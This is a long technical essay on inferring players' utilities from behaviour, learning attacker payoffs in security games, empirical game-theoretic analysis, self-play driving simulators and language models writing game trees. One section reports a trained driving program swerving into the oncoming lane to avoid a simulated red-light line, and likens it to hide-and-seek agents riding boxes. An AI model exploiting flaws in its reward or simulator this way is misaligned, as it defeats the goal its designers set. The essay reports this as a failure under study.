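A regulator who sets fishing quotas could ask each company what its catch is worth, but a company that wants a larger quota has a reason to exaggerate. The fleets' past behaviour may be better evidence. If a boat burns extra fuel to reach a distant fishing ground, its owner presumably expects the extra fish to be worth more than the fuel. Inverse game theory generalises this reasoning. The analyst observes how people play, assumes that they are rational in some specified sense, and looks for utilities that would make their behaviour an equilibrium.

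### One observed outcome, two different games

Ana's and Ben's agents can each cooperate (C) or defect (D). An observer can see their choices but not their payoffs. Let u(D, C) be Ana's utility when she defects and Ben cooperates, and p(D, C) the share of rounds in which that happens. In equilibrium, Ana can't gain on average by defecting whenever she would have cooperated, or by cooperating whenever she would have defected:

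p(C, C) [u(C, C) − u(D, C)] + p(C, D) [u(C, D) − u(D, D)] ≥ 0

p(D, C) [u(D, C) − u(C, C)] + p(D, D) [u(D, D) − u(C, D)] ≥ 0

Two similar inequalities apply to Ben. The four inequalities together define a correlated equilibrium, which is broader than a Nash equilibrium because it lets the players respond to a shared signal such as a traffic light.

If both players always defect, p(D, D) is 1 and the other shares are 0. The first inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, and the second becomes u(D, D) ≥ u(C, D). The observer therefore learns only that Ana likes mutual defection at least as much as cooperating alone. Ben never cooperated, so nothing in the data bears on what Ana would get if he did. At least two well-known games fit (Ana's payoff comes first):

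| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| Only Ana cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Only Ben cooperates | 5, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A million more rounds of mutual defection would fit both games equally well. The utilities are therefore not identifiable from this behaviour, meaning that no amount of such data could determine them.

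The difference matters if Ana and Ben can talk before they play. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ana would gain by promising to cooperate and then defecting, so Ben has no reason to believe her, and he would do better by defecting even if he believed her. In the coordination game, Ana wants to keep her promise if Ben believes it, because she gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She also has no reason to lie, because if she meant to defect, she would want Ben to defect too, which would give her 2 instead of 1. A short conversation could therefore raise their payoffs from 2 each to 5 each.

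Utilities of zero for every outcome also fit, because Ana would then be indifferent between all outcomes and any behaviour would satisfy both inequalities. The same problem arises when inferring a single agent's utilities from its behaviour, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that games add a second ambiguity. A single agent's optimal strategies all have the same value, but a game can have several equilibria with different values, and the observer sees only one of them.

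### Assumptions that narrow the answer

An analyst can rule out more utilities by assuming more about how the players reached their equilibrium. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) covers five versions of the problem, each with a different assumption. In one, the players reach the Nash equilibrium with the highest total utility. If that were true of Ana and Ben, an analyst who saw them both defect could rule out the coordination game, because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that game with a total of 10 instead of 4. But people sometimes get stuck in bad equilibria, and an analyst who assumes otherwise will mistake a failure to coordinate for a conflict of interest.

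Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, combine data from several games to narrow down the players' possible utilities. They assume that a few parameters determine each player's utilities. For example, a commuter's cost might be the sum of the delays on each road, where each delay depends on the number of cars. The equilibrium inequalities are linear in the parameters, so linear programming, a standard method, can solve them efficiently. They require each player's parameters to add up to 1, which excludes the all-zero solution. If different roads are closed on different days, they put every day's inequalities into the same linear program, and each added day can only shrink the set of solutions.

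A single observation under different rules could show which of the two games Ana and Ben are playing. Suppose Ben moves first and cooperates, perhaps by mistake, and Ana sees this before choosing. If she cooperates, u(C, C) must be at least u(D, C), which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. If she defects, u(D, C) must be at least u(C, C), which rules out the coordination game.

The method requires the analyst to know the structure of the game, such as which players affect each other. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that inferring both the structure and the utilities is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method that always works.

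Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, showed how to predict behaviour without first settling on one set of utilities. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time and fuel. A player's regret is how much they could gain on average from a change like "take the highway whenever I would have taken the bridge". The researchers consider only predictions that would involve no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are, and choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly.

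In a test with seven simulated drivers, each with a choice of four routes, there were 4⁷ = 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. Simply counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate, but only after about 10,000 observations.

### What mistakes reveal

A player who never makes mistakes reveals which action is best but not by how much. If players follow the quantal response model, like the attackers in the security games, how often they make a mistake indicates how much utility it loses them.

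Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, use the quantal response equilibrium to learn payoffs in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Their program starts with an initial guess at the payoffs, computes the equilibrium and compares it with the observed actions. It then calculates how a small change in each payoff would affect the fit, and adjusts the payoffs to improve it. This wouldn't work with Nash equilibria, which can jump when a payoff changes slightly.

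A zero-sum game with three actions for each player has nine payoffs, but the players' action frequencies provide only four independent numbers, too few to determine all nine. Ling and colleagues therefore restrict the payoffs. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the payoffs depend on only three unknown numbers. With such restrictions, their program recovered the unknown parameters of this game, a one-card poker game and a security game.

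Freihaut and Ramponi apply the idea to two hunters who each choose Stag or Hare. Each gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and 0 if they choose differently. The observer doesn't know these payoffs but knows that they are the same for both hunters. The observer also knows each hunter's λ, which is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second (a higher λ means fewer mistakes). The first hunter chooses Stag 78% of the time and the second 89%.

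Let a be the advantage of Stag over Hare when the other hunter chooses Stag, and b the advantage of Hare over Stag when the other chooses Hare. In the quantal response model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing Stag equals λ times its average advantage, so

0.89a − 0.11b = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78a − 0.22b = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 ≈ 2.09

The solution, a ≈ 3 and b ≈ 1, is correct, but it depends on the hunters having different values of λ. If both had the same λ and chose Stag equally often, the two equations would be identical.

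The solution also can't show whether the hunters would benefit from talking. They actually get 3 for Stag together and 1 for Hare together, but a and b would be the same if Hare together gave them 6 and choosing Stag alone gave 5. If they could talk, they would agree on Stag with the actual payoffs and on Hare with the changed ones. When players choose simultaneously, their choices show how their payoffs depend on their own actions, but not how much they care about what the other player does. Letting one hunter move first would help, because that hunter could choose between Stag together and Hare together, knowing that the other would probably follow.

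Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on mistakes to leave the game with a single equilibrium, which works only if mistakes are common enough. If λ is 5 for both hunters, mistakes are too rare, and the same game has one equilibrium in which they almost always choose Stag and another in which they almost always choose Hare.

One analysis of Markov games bounds how much data an analyst needs to recover the set of rewards that fit the players' behaviour. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, and therefore exponentially with the number of players. It also grows 16-fold when the rarest action becomes half as likely. The analysis identifies the reward itself, up to a constant, only in zero-sum games where the reward is the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second's. In such a game, each player's action with the best immediate reward is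 the same whatever the other player does, which removes much of the strategic problem.

Other methods choose one of the many sets of utilities that fit the observed behaviour. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model agents that take turns revising their actions, each responding imperfectly to the others, until the pattern of play settles. They look for the rewards that make the recorded behaviour most likely. According to a survey, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), their method did better than one that only imitates behaviour on tasks involving navigation, communication and keeping an opponent away from a goal. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) proposes choosing a point in the middle of the set of utilities that fit, so that small errors in the observed behaviour are less likely to rule out the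 chosen point.

### Learning what an attacker wants

A defender who faces frequent attacks can learn the attacker's payoffs, instead of guessing them, by trying out different patrols. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia describe how in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*. Suppose one guard protects two targets, and the attacker gets nothing from a guarded target. The attacker may value both targets at 1, or only the first. If the defender guards the first target two thirds of the time and the second one third, an attacker who values both expects 1/3 from the first and 2/3 from the second, and so attacks the second. An attacker who values only the first attacks the first, so the defender can tell from a single attack which kind of attacker it faces.

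With more targets and no list of possible attackers, the defender can still learn by trying a schedule and seeing which target is attacked. Some schedules draw the attack to target 1, others to target 2, and so on. The method searches each of these groups for the schedule that is best for the defender, without working out the attacker's payoffs. Blum and colleagues report that the number of attacks required grows only polynomially with the number of targets, n. That may still be far too many, because the fastest search procedure they cite needs roughly n⁴·⁵ attacks, or more than 11,000 for eight airport terminals, even ignoring some further factors.

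Experimenting can also be dangerous. In another of their examples, an attack on the first target while it is unguarded would be a disaster. The attacker is equally likely to value that target twice as much as the second or just as much as the second. Guarding the first target 60% of the time would reveal which is true after one attack, but there is a 50% chance that the attack would be on the first target, which is unguarded 40% of the time. If the possible loss is large enough compared with the number of rounds, the defender should guard the first target two thirds of the time in every round, even though this never reveals how much the attacker values it.

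Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, use past attacks, so the defender doesn't have to run risky experiments. They assume a quantal attacker whose utility for target t is wₜxₜ + cₜ, where xₜ is the probability that a guard covers it. Comparing the number of attacks on target t and target n gives

ln(attacks on t / attacks on n) = (wₜxₜ + cₜ) − (wₙxₙ + cₙ)

Each schedule the defender has used supplies n − 1 such equations. There are 2n − 1 unknowns, because adding the same constant to every target's utility doesn't change the attacker's choices. Two schedules give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that three are enough if the schedules differ enough and there are enough attacks under each. Suppose the defender's payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If every estimated utility is within a small error ε of the true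 one, apart from a constant shared by all targets, a schedule based on the estimates gives the defender a payoff within 8ε of the best possible.

The attacker's mistakes make this possible. A perfect attacker keeps choosing the same target under a given schedule, which reveals little about the others.

In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, more than 2,000 attacks under each of the three schedules were enough to predict every target's share of attacks to within about 2 percentage points. That is a lot of data, but Haghtalab and colleagues note that rangers in some areas find over 1,000 poachers' snares a year. They also used data from earlier experiments in which people played the attacker, and for each set of payoffs compared learning from the three most different schedules with learning from the three most similar. The most different schedules gave better predictions in 19 of 22 cases in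 one experiment and 7 of 8 in another.

Records from real parks show where rangers went but not the probabilities behind the patrols, so Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols in a given period, such as one winter, as coming from a single random schedule. Defenders also don't see attacks in places they don't visit, a more serious problem that Qian (2015) identifies in *To Handle, to Learn and to Manipulate the Attacker's (Uncertain) Payoffs*. If two valleys contain the same number of snares but rangers visit one four times as often, they may find about four times as many there and conclude that poachers prefer it. The simulations and experiments avoided this problem because they recorded every attack.

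### Asking for comparisons

People who can't put a number on an outcome can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person or program (the "teacher") compares two short recordings of behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict the answers. If the model gives the recordings total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the teacher will prefer the second with probability

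exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 3, for example, this is about 73%. Developers use this method widely to train language models.

Natalia Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that when several agents act together, data covering only the equilibrium can't reliably identify it. The data should also cover what happens when any one agent departs from it. For example, confirming that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium requires comparing it with the case where only Ana defects and the case where only Ben does. Covering these departures takes far less data than covering every joint action. For three robots with six actions each, a joint action has 15 such departures, out of 215 other joint actions.

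*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, August 2026) introduced MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own teacher. Judging a whole team at once can be confusing, so each teacher judges only how well one agent did its job and helped the others. MAGPIE trains a separate reward model for each agent, and the sum of the models' outputs becomes the team's reward in QMIX, a standard learning algorithm. It keeps collecting comparisons from the teachers during training so that they cover the behaviour the agents are currently learning.

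Mu and colleagues prove that the agents' strategies approach a Nash equilibrium as the number of comparisons grows, but only under strong assumptions. A teacher must prefer a change in an agent's behaviour exactly when it improves the team's result, and a teacher who can judge that has already solved the credit assignment problem. The comparisons must cover every situation relevant to the agent, and all the reward models must use the same scale. If one teacher's answers produce larger numbers, that teacher has more influence on the sum, much as multiplying Ana's utilities by 10 let her outvote Ben.

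The tests used three small standard tasks and a simulated phone factory. In the standard tasks, agents had to spread out over landmarks, guide a partner to a landmark by sending signals, or help each other reach separate landmarks. In the factory, three agents controlled the speed of successive stages of production. The true reward added 0.5 for each finished job and subtracted 1 for each job that overflowed a queue and 0.02 for each unit of energy used.

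MAGPIE performed about as well on all four tasks as the main baseline, QMIX trained directly on the true reward, although it learned slightly more slowly and finished slightly lower on the landmark-covering task. Mu and colleagues plot these results, averaged over five runs, but don't state the scores. Training times were nearly the same (15.44 hours against 15.38 on the landmark task, for example). In each round of feedback, every agent's teacher compared 300 pairs of recordings.

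The teachers in the MAGPIE experiments were hand-written rules, not people. The rules scored each agent's behaviour and picked the recording with the higher total. In the factory, for example, they rewarded throughput and penalised overflowing queues. Each agent's rules were therefore already very like a reward function. The experiments show that MAGPIE can recover a useful reward from consistent comparisons, but they did not test whether human experts would be as consistent.

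MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that learn from judgements of the whole team. But Mu and colleagues gave those methods a random answer whenever the individual teachers disagreed about a pair of recordings, to imitate an overloaded human judge. A real judge might handle many of those disagreements sensibly, so the comparison is weak evidence that separate teachers are better.

### Predicting behaviour under new rules

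The main reason to infer utilities, instead of just recording what people do, is to predict what they will do when something changes. Waugh and colleagues tested such predictions by changing their drivers' game in four ways after learning had finished. The table shows prediction errors for their method and for a standard statistical model using the same features.

| Change | Statistical model | Waugh and colleagues |
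|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

A prediction based on the drivers' true behaviour would have had an error of about 2.7, and one that treated all outcomes as equally likely would have had an error of about 6.8. The method therefore came fairly close to the best possible result, even for a road that didn't exist when the data were collected.

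The conditions were favourable because the drivers were simulated, the analysts knew which features the drivers cared about, and the new highway was only a new combination of time, distance, fuel and stops. If the city had built a railway instead, the analysts could not have learned from past driving how much commuters value being able to read on the way.

A new rule can also change what people want. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that when Israeli day-care centres started fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. One explanation is that the parents had felt guilty about being late, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could pay for. A model using utilities inferred from their earlier behaviour would have predicted that fewer parents would come late.

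Analysts can check in advance whether their data are good enough for a particular prediction. Kuleshov and Schrijvers note that their method describes the entire set of utilities that fit the data, which indicates how confident an analyst should be. If all of them imply the same response to a new rule, the analyst can predict that response without knowing which one is correct. For Ana and Ben, every set of utilities that fits implies that mutual defection would still be an equilibrium if all the payoffs doubled. But some imply that a conversation would help and others imply that it wouldn't, and more observations of silent play won't show which are correct.

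## Can a simulator replace a written description of the game?

An analyst can watch Ana and Ben defect for years without learning what would happen if they cooperated. In a simulator, the analyst can make the players cooperate and record the result. Someone still has to program what each action does and how outcomes are scored, but doesn't have to fill in a payoff for every combination of strategies.

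A simulator can include details that would never fit in a table, such as thousands of participants who differ from one another. Running it produces an empirical game, a game model whose payoffs are estimated from simulated play. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than two decades of this approach.

### Adding one strategy at a time

A simulated market may allow billions of strategies, so the analyst starts with a few and works in a loop:

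1. Choose some promising strategies for each player.
2. Run the simulator many times on combinations of them, and average each player's payoffs.
3. Put the averages in a table and solve it, usually for a Nash equilibrium.
4. Search outside the table for a strategy that would earn some player more against that solution.
5. If the search finds one, add it to the table and return to step 2.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the analyst starts with only Rock.

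| Round | Strategies in the table | Solution | Best reply to the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | Nothing does better |

The loop stops at the game's real equilibrium. An analyst who gave up after the second round would have recommended Paper every time.

Early studies relied on strategies that people had written. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, instead repeatedly calculates the best reply to the current solution and adds it to the set of strategies. If the game is finite and every reply is truly the best one, the algorithm can stop only at an equilibrium of the whole game, though it may have to add every strategy first.

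No program can calculate an exact best reply in a game as large as StarCraft. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximates one by training a reinforcement learning agent against fixed opponent strategies. It then adds the resulting policy to the table.

*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2022) explains that PSRO leaves open which mixture of opponents the new agent should face. Using the table's Nash equilibrium gives double oracle, while using an even mix of everything in the table gives fictitious play, a much older procedure. The choice affects what the search finds. In the second round above, the best reply to the equilibrium is Scissors, but the best reply to an even mix of Rock and Paper is Paper again.

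A trained reply is only the best one that training found, so when PSRO stops finding improvements, the learning algorithm may have missed some.

A table also treats each strategy as a single choice, even if it consists of hundreds of moves. Konicki and colleagues instead keep part of the game's tree, so runs of different strategies that reach the same situation can contribute to the same estimate. In their three test games, this gave more accurate payoff estimates from the same simulation data.

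### How many runs are enough?

A strategy can look good because it was lucky in the simulator. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, calculate how many runs an analyst needs to guard against this. Suppose every payoff lies in a range of width c, the table contains K payoffs, and the analyst runs each combination m times. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average in the table is then within

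ε = c √( ln(2K/δ) / 2m )

of the value it would approach after endless runs. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray.

Two players with ten strategies each have 100 combinations and therefore 200 payoffs. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, and the analyst wants errors of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, solving for m gives

m = ln(2 × 200 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = ln(8,000) / 0.005 ≈ 1,797.4

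The analyst needs 1,798 runs of each combination, or 179,800 in all. Estimating just one payoff this well would take 738 runs, so estimating all 200 at once with the same confidence takes only about 2.4 times as many runs per combination. Halving the error adds more runs than that, multiplying the number by four.

If the analyst finds an equilibrium in the table, no player in the simulator can gain more than 0.1 on average by switching to another of the ten strategies. The limit is twice the error because the table's payoff may be 0.05 too high for the player's current strategy and 0.05 too low for the alternative. Every true equilibrium of the simulated game is also an approximate equilibrium in the table, within the same margin.

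Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use a second algorithm that saves simulator runs by no longer sampling a combination of strategies once the data rule it out as an equilibrium. Hoeffding's inequality also tends to overstate the chance of error, because it uses only the payoffs' range. In the researchers' experiments, the estimates were accurate more often than the theory predicted.

The guarantee covers only the strategies in the table. An eleventh strategy could do as much damage as unlisted bets did to the four-action poker bot. The guarantee also assumes the simulator is accurate. If a bug adds 0.2 to one strategy's payoff, more runs will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong payoff.

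### How one more strategy changed a conclusion

Introduction-based routing is a proposed set of rules for making computer networks harder to attack. A computer can form a new connection only if another computer it is already connected to introduces it. Each computer tracks its contacts' behavior and passes on reports of attacks. Earlier simulations had shown that such a network resists attacks if every honest participant follows the rules. Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, asked whether self-interested participants would follow them.

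The largest simulated network had 4,956 computers: 4,851 clients, 49 servers, 49 internet service providers and 7 "roots" that linked the providers. One run took about ten minutes, so 179,800 runs would have taken a single processor more than three years. Solving a game with thousands of players is also impractical, so the researchers merged the computers into six players. Each of the three client players, for example, chose a strategy for 1,617 clients and received their average payoff.

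A strategy was a list of settings, such as how bad a reputation had to be before a computer refused an introduction. The researchers classified certain settings as compliant. They began with the designers' recommended strategy and one that ignored reputations and accepted everybody, plus a few variations. After solving each table, their program looked for a better reply by changing the settings in small steps. It alternated between compliant and non-compliant replies, so that the researchers wouldn't reach either conclusion just because they hadn't looked for evidence against it. Between May 2012 and May 2013, they ran well over three million simulations of three networks.

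On the first network, attackers targeted only servers. The servers complied in all 11 of the best approximate equilibria, using a strategy found by the search that clearly beat the designers' own. Complying had little effect on the other computers' payoffs, so their behaviour varied. On the second network, attackers also targeted clients, and servers and clients both complied in all 13 of the best solutions.

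On the third network, attackers again targeted both. In the 33rd and final round of the search, the program added one more client strategy, and the only equilibrium changed:

| | Without the last strategy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Comply | Comply |
| Service providers | Don't comply | Don't comply |
| Roots | Comply | Don't comply |
| Servers | Comply | Don't comply |

The new client strategy was a different way of following the rules, but it was enough to make the servers and roots stop following them. Wellman and colleagues have no definitive explanation, but they suggest that, in general, once enough participants comply, the network is safe enough that the rest have little reason to.

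The researchers treat the result as only weak evidence that servers would break the rules. The servers' new strategy was close to the boundary of compliance, which the researchers had drawn somewhat arbitrarily. A compliant alternative would have lowered a server's payoff by only 22, when servers' payoffs generally exceeded a million. The researchers also ran only about 21 simulations per combination on this network, so a difference that small could be noise.

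Still, a team that stopped one round earlier would have reported that servers comply, and a 34th round might have reversed the result again. The search usually ends because time runs out. The finding about service providers is safer, since they broke the rules both before and after the change.

### Learning to drive among copies

A routing strategy has only a few settings to vary, but a driving strategy must choose an action several times a second in situations nobody has listed. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program at Apple by having it practise among copies of itself, with one network controlling every road user from pedestrians to trucks. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran tens of thousands of worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each. In under ten days the program drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about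 9,500 years of driving, without any data from human drivers.

The engineers had to build those worlds from eight synthetic maps, which they stretched and flipped into 128 versions, and formulas for how vehicles respond to steering and acceleration. Each vehicle received the positions and speeds of others nearby but not their destinations. To represent bad drivers, the engineers made up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to detect the others and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They also limited red lights to 10 seconds. The driving program gives less weight to later rewards, so with longer waits, even a driver with a heavy penalty for running red lights might have gained by doing so.

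Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied the reward between vehicles instead of trying to find one correct reward. It had nine terms, including reaching a destination, colliding, crossing a stop line at a red light and driving uncomfortably, and each vehicle got its own random weights on these terms. Some vehicles drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network received the weights of the vehicle it was controlling but not those of the others, so it learned to drive in any requested style and to cope with vehicles whose style it didn't know. After training, the engineers could change the weights without retraining the network.

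Random weights let the engineers put off choosing a reward, but somebody must still set the range of weights before training and eventually choose the final ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) observes that the design effort moves from shaping the reward to searching for a good distribution of weights.

With cautious weights for every driver, the program averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in Gigaflow. Americans average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the program shared the road with copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that other drivers trained by self-play caused almost no collisions when driving among others of the same type, but caused more when the surrounding traffic followed a standard driving formula.

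The tests outside Gigaflow are better evidence. Without further training, the program beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks built by other groups, two of them from recordings of real traffic, so it had learned more than the quirks of one simulator. On one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be both avoidable and the program's fault.

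However, the other cars in both recording-based benchmarks followed versions of the same driving formula, so the program still wasn't driving among people who could react to it. The benchmarks also use different standards for good driving. One penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, while another ignores red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation.

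### Preparing for a real city

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, want to put such a program in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two networks on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes. The networks scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on one standard benchmark, compared with 93 for Apple's. They were about a tenth the size of Apple's and had trained for 57 and 630 simulated years instead of 9,500. The scores alone therefore can't show what went wrong, so the researchers inspected the failures individually.

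In their simulator, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car gets a penalty for touching it. The program sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to drive around the line, exploiting a flaw in the simulator much as OpenAI's seekers did when they rode on boxes. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers inspected. In most of the others, the program had crossed the line before the light turned red, which was legal in its simulator, but the benchmark also required the car to be fully inside the junction by then.

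The researchers also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car approaching from a side road marked with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the program changed who gave way in only one encounter. The copies of the program had evidently learned a convention that worked among themselves, like the robots that all pass on the left, but it wasn't the one human drivers use.

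The program also stopped for only 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, it drove in front of them 15% of the time. As of August 2026, Sisask and colleagues considered the collision rate too high for real roads.

### Two tests on a Tennessee highway

Controllers trained in a simulator have already affected traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Drivers there regularly produce stop-and-go waves, in which one car brakes and those behind it brake harder, even without an accident or obstacle ahead. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities tried to smooth these waves with 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the researchers trained more than 150 drivers and sent them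 around two fixed routes.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one of the consortium's controllers, which learned in a simulation based on recorded trips along the highway, and reports notable fuel savings even when only a few cars used it. Recordings supply realistic traffic, but they can't show how the drivers would have reacted to a car that wasn't there, so a simulation has to rely on assumptions about their reactions.

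The researchers recorded traffic with 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of highway. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) says the cameras can follow every vehicle with little obstruction. Members of the team later reported a trend of about 15% to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars, but cautioned that precise measurement from video was difficult. The cameras record only movement, so even this figure depends on a model of how much energy a movement takes. The effect of 100 cars is also hard to isolate because the highway carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and traffic varies from day to day.

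A second system on the same highway has run for much longer. Since 8 March 2024, 67 learning agents have set the speed limits on electronic signs along 17 miles of road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe it as the first field deployment of its kind. They trained eight agents in a traffic simulator, assuming that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs but that these drivers would also slow the cars behind them. The reward had three weighted terms, which penalised high limits in congestion, encouraged gradual slowing before a jam, and favoured high limits when the road was clear.

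US standards allow the speed limit to fall by at most 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic, so a sequence of 70, 60 and 50 is acceptable but 70, 50 and 30 isn't. The reward encouraged the agents to follow this rule but couldn't guarantee it, so Zhang and colleagues blocked any choice that broke the rule before it reached the signs. They added further safeguards to satisfy the highway's operators. Even so, the agents' decisions controlled the signs up to 98% of the time.

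In six months the agents made about 35 million decisions. They warned drivers of slow traffic 14% more accurately than the previous control system and responded to unexpected congestion in 75% less time. The crash rate fell by 26% from one year to the next, but that figure is preliminary, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as weather or changes in traffic. The results for warning accuracy and response time are more convincing because they compare the agents with a specific alternative.

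This is good evidence that agents trained together in a simulator can do useful work outside it. But the task was unusually like a game. Each agent chose from five speeds, the signs were fixed in place, and one authority controlled all of them. The agents had no rivals, and engineers could write the most important safety rules as simple limits on what the signs displayed.

### Where the specification work goes

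With a simulator, engineers can describe a game in small pieces, such as how a car turns and what its driver can see. The computer then works out what happens when 150 drivers meet in a combination nobody anticipated. This saves a lot of writing, but the pieces have to be right, because a learning program is very good at finding and exploiting errors in them.

At Apple, crashes eventually became so rare that most of the remaining ones were caused by bugs in the simulator. The engineers trained one policy after another, watched videos of the failures and looked for coding errors. Some cars had "left the road" by crossing gaps less than a millimetre wide between neighbouring lanes. Each round of repairs turned up new bugs, and fixing them improved training and the benchmark scores.

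Scoring can be harder to fix. Sisask and colleagues want to reward a car for giving way at a stop line, but they haven't found a general algorithm for deciding whether it did. Geometry alone is enough to detect a collision, but a car that slows down may be giving way or just approaching a bend.

Alternatively, data on human driving can cover what the score leaves out. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and relies on a small amount of human data for the rest. *SPACeR* (2025) describes unhumanlike behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and trains its drivers with a reward from a model of how people drive. Engineers then don't have to define courtesy in code, but they have to decide whose driving to copy, and a system trained on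 recordings of people who speed or cut in will learn those habits too.

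## Can language models write the game or the reward?

In the driving simulators, people wrote the road rules, the physics and the reward by hand, and spent much of their time repairing them. Language models can write code from a plain description, so they might do part of this work. Researchers have used them to turn written descriptions into games that software can solve, and to write reward functions for learning agents.

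### Translating a description into a game tree

*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) uses a language model to write the game and Gambit, a widely used game theory program, to solve it. The paper's system, GameInterpreter, writes each game as a tree. Every branching point belongs to a player or to chance, every branch is a move, and every endpoint has a payoff for each player.

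A game tree shows moves one after another, even if the players move at the same time. If a player can't see an earlier move, the tree groups the branching points that the player can't tell apart into an information set. In the small game where (Down, Left) was the only equilibrium, the column player's two branching points, one after Up and one after Down, belong to the same information set. If a translator leaves out the line of code that joins them, the column player can see the row player's move, and the best play changes to (Up, Right). The code still runs, so no error message will reveal the mistake.

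GameInterpreter therefore deals with hidden information before anything else:

1. The model reads the description and three worked examples, then writes only the code that groups branching points, with its reasons in comments.
2. It reads the description again, together with that code and some guidance on using Gambit, and writes a program that builds the whole tree.
3. If the program fails, the system sends the error message back to the model with advice on common mistakes. The model gets up to three attempts.
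4. Gambit reads the finished tree and computes the equilibria.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 18 games. The largest was Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with 25 decision points and 30 possible endings. They altered some familiar games and invented three new ones so that the models couldn't just recall a published answer. Each model translated each game five times, and the researchers checked the trees by hand. The table shows how many games each model got right at least once and, in brackets, how many it got right all five times.

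| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Write the game file directly | 4 (2) | 4 (2) |
| Write code for Gambit | 7 (5) | 9 (6) |
| Code, with error repair | 7 (5) | 9 (6) |
| Code, with the hidden-information step | 15 (2) | 17 (9) |
| Code, with both | 15 (6) | 18 (11) |

GPT-3.5 never got more than one game right. For the other two models, the hidden-information step accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-4o with error repair got 2 of the 11 games with hidden information right without this step and all 11 with it.

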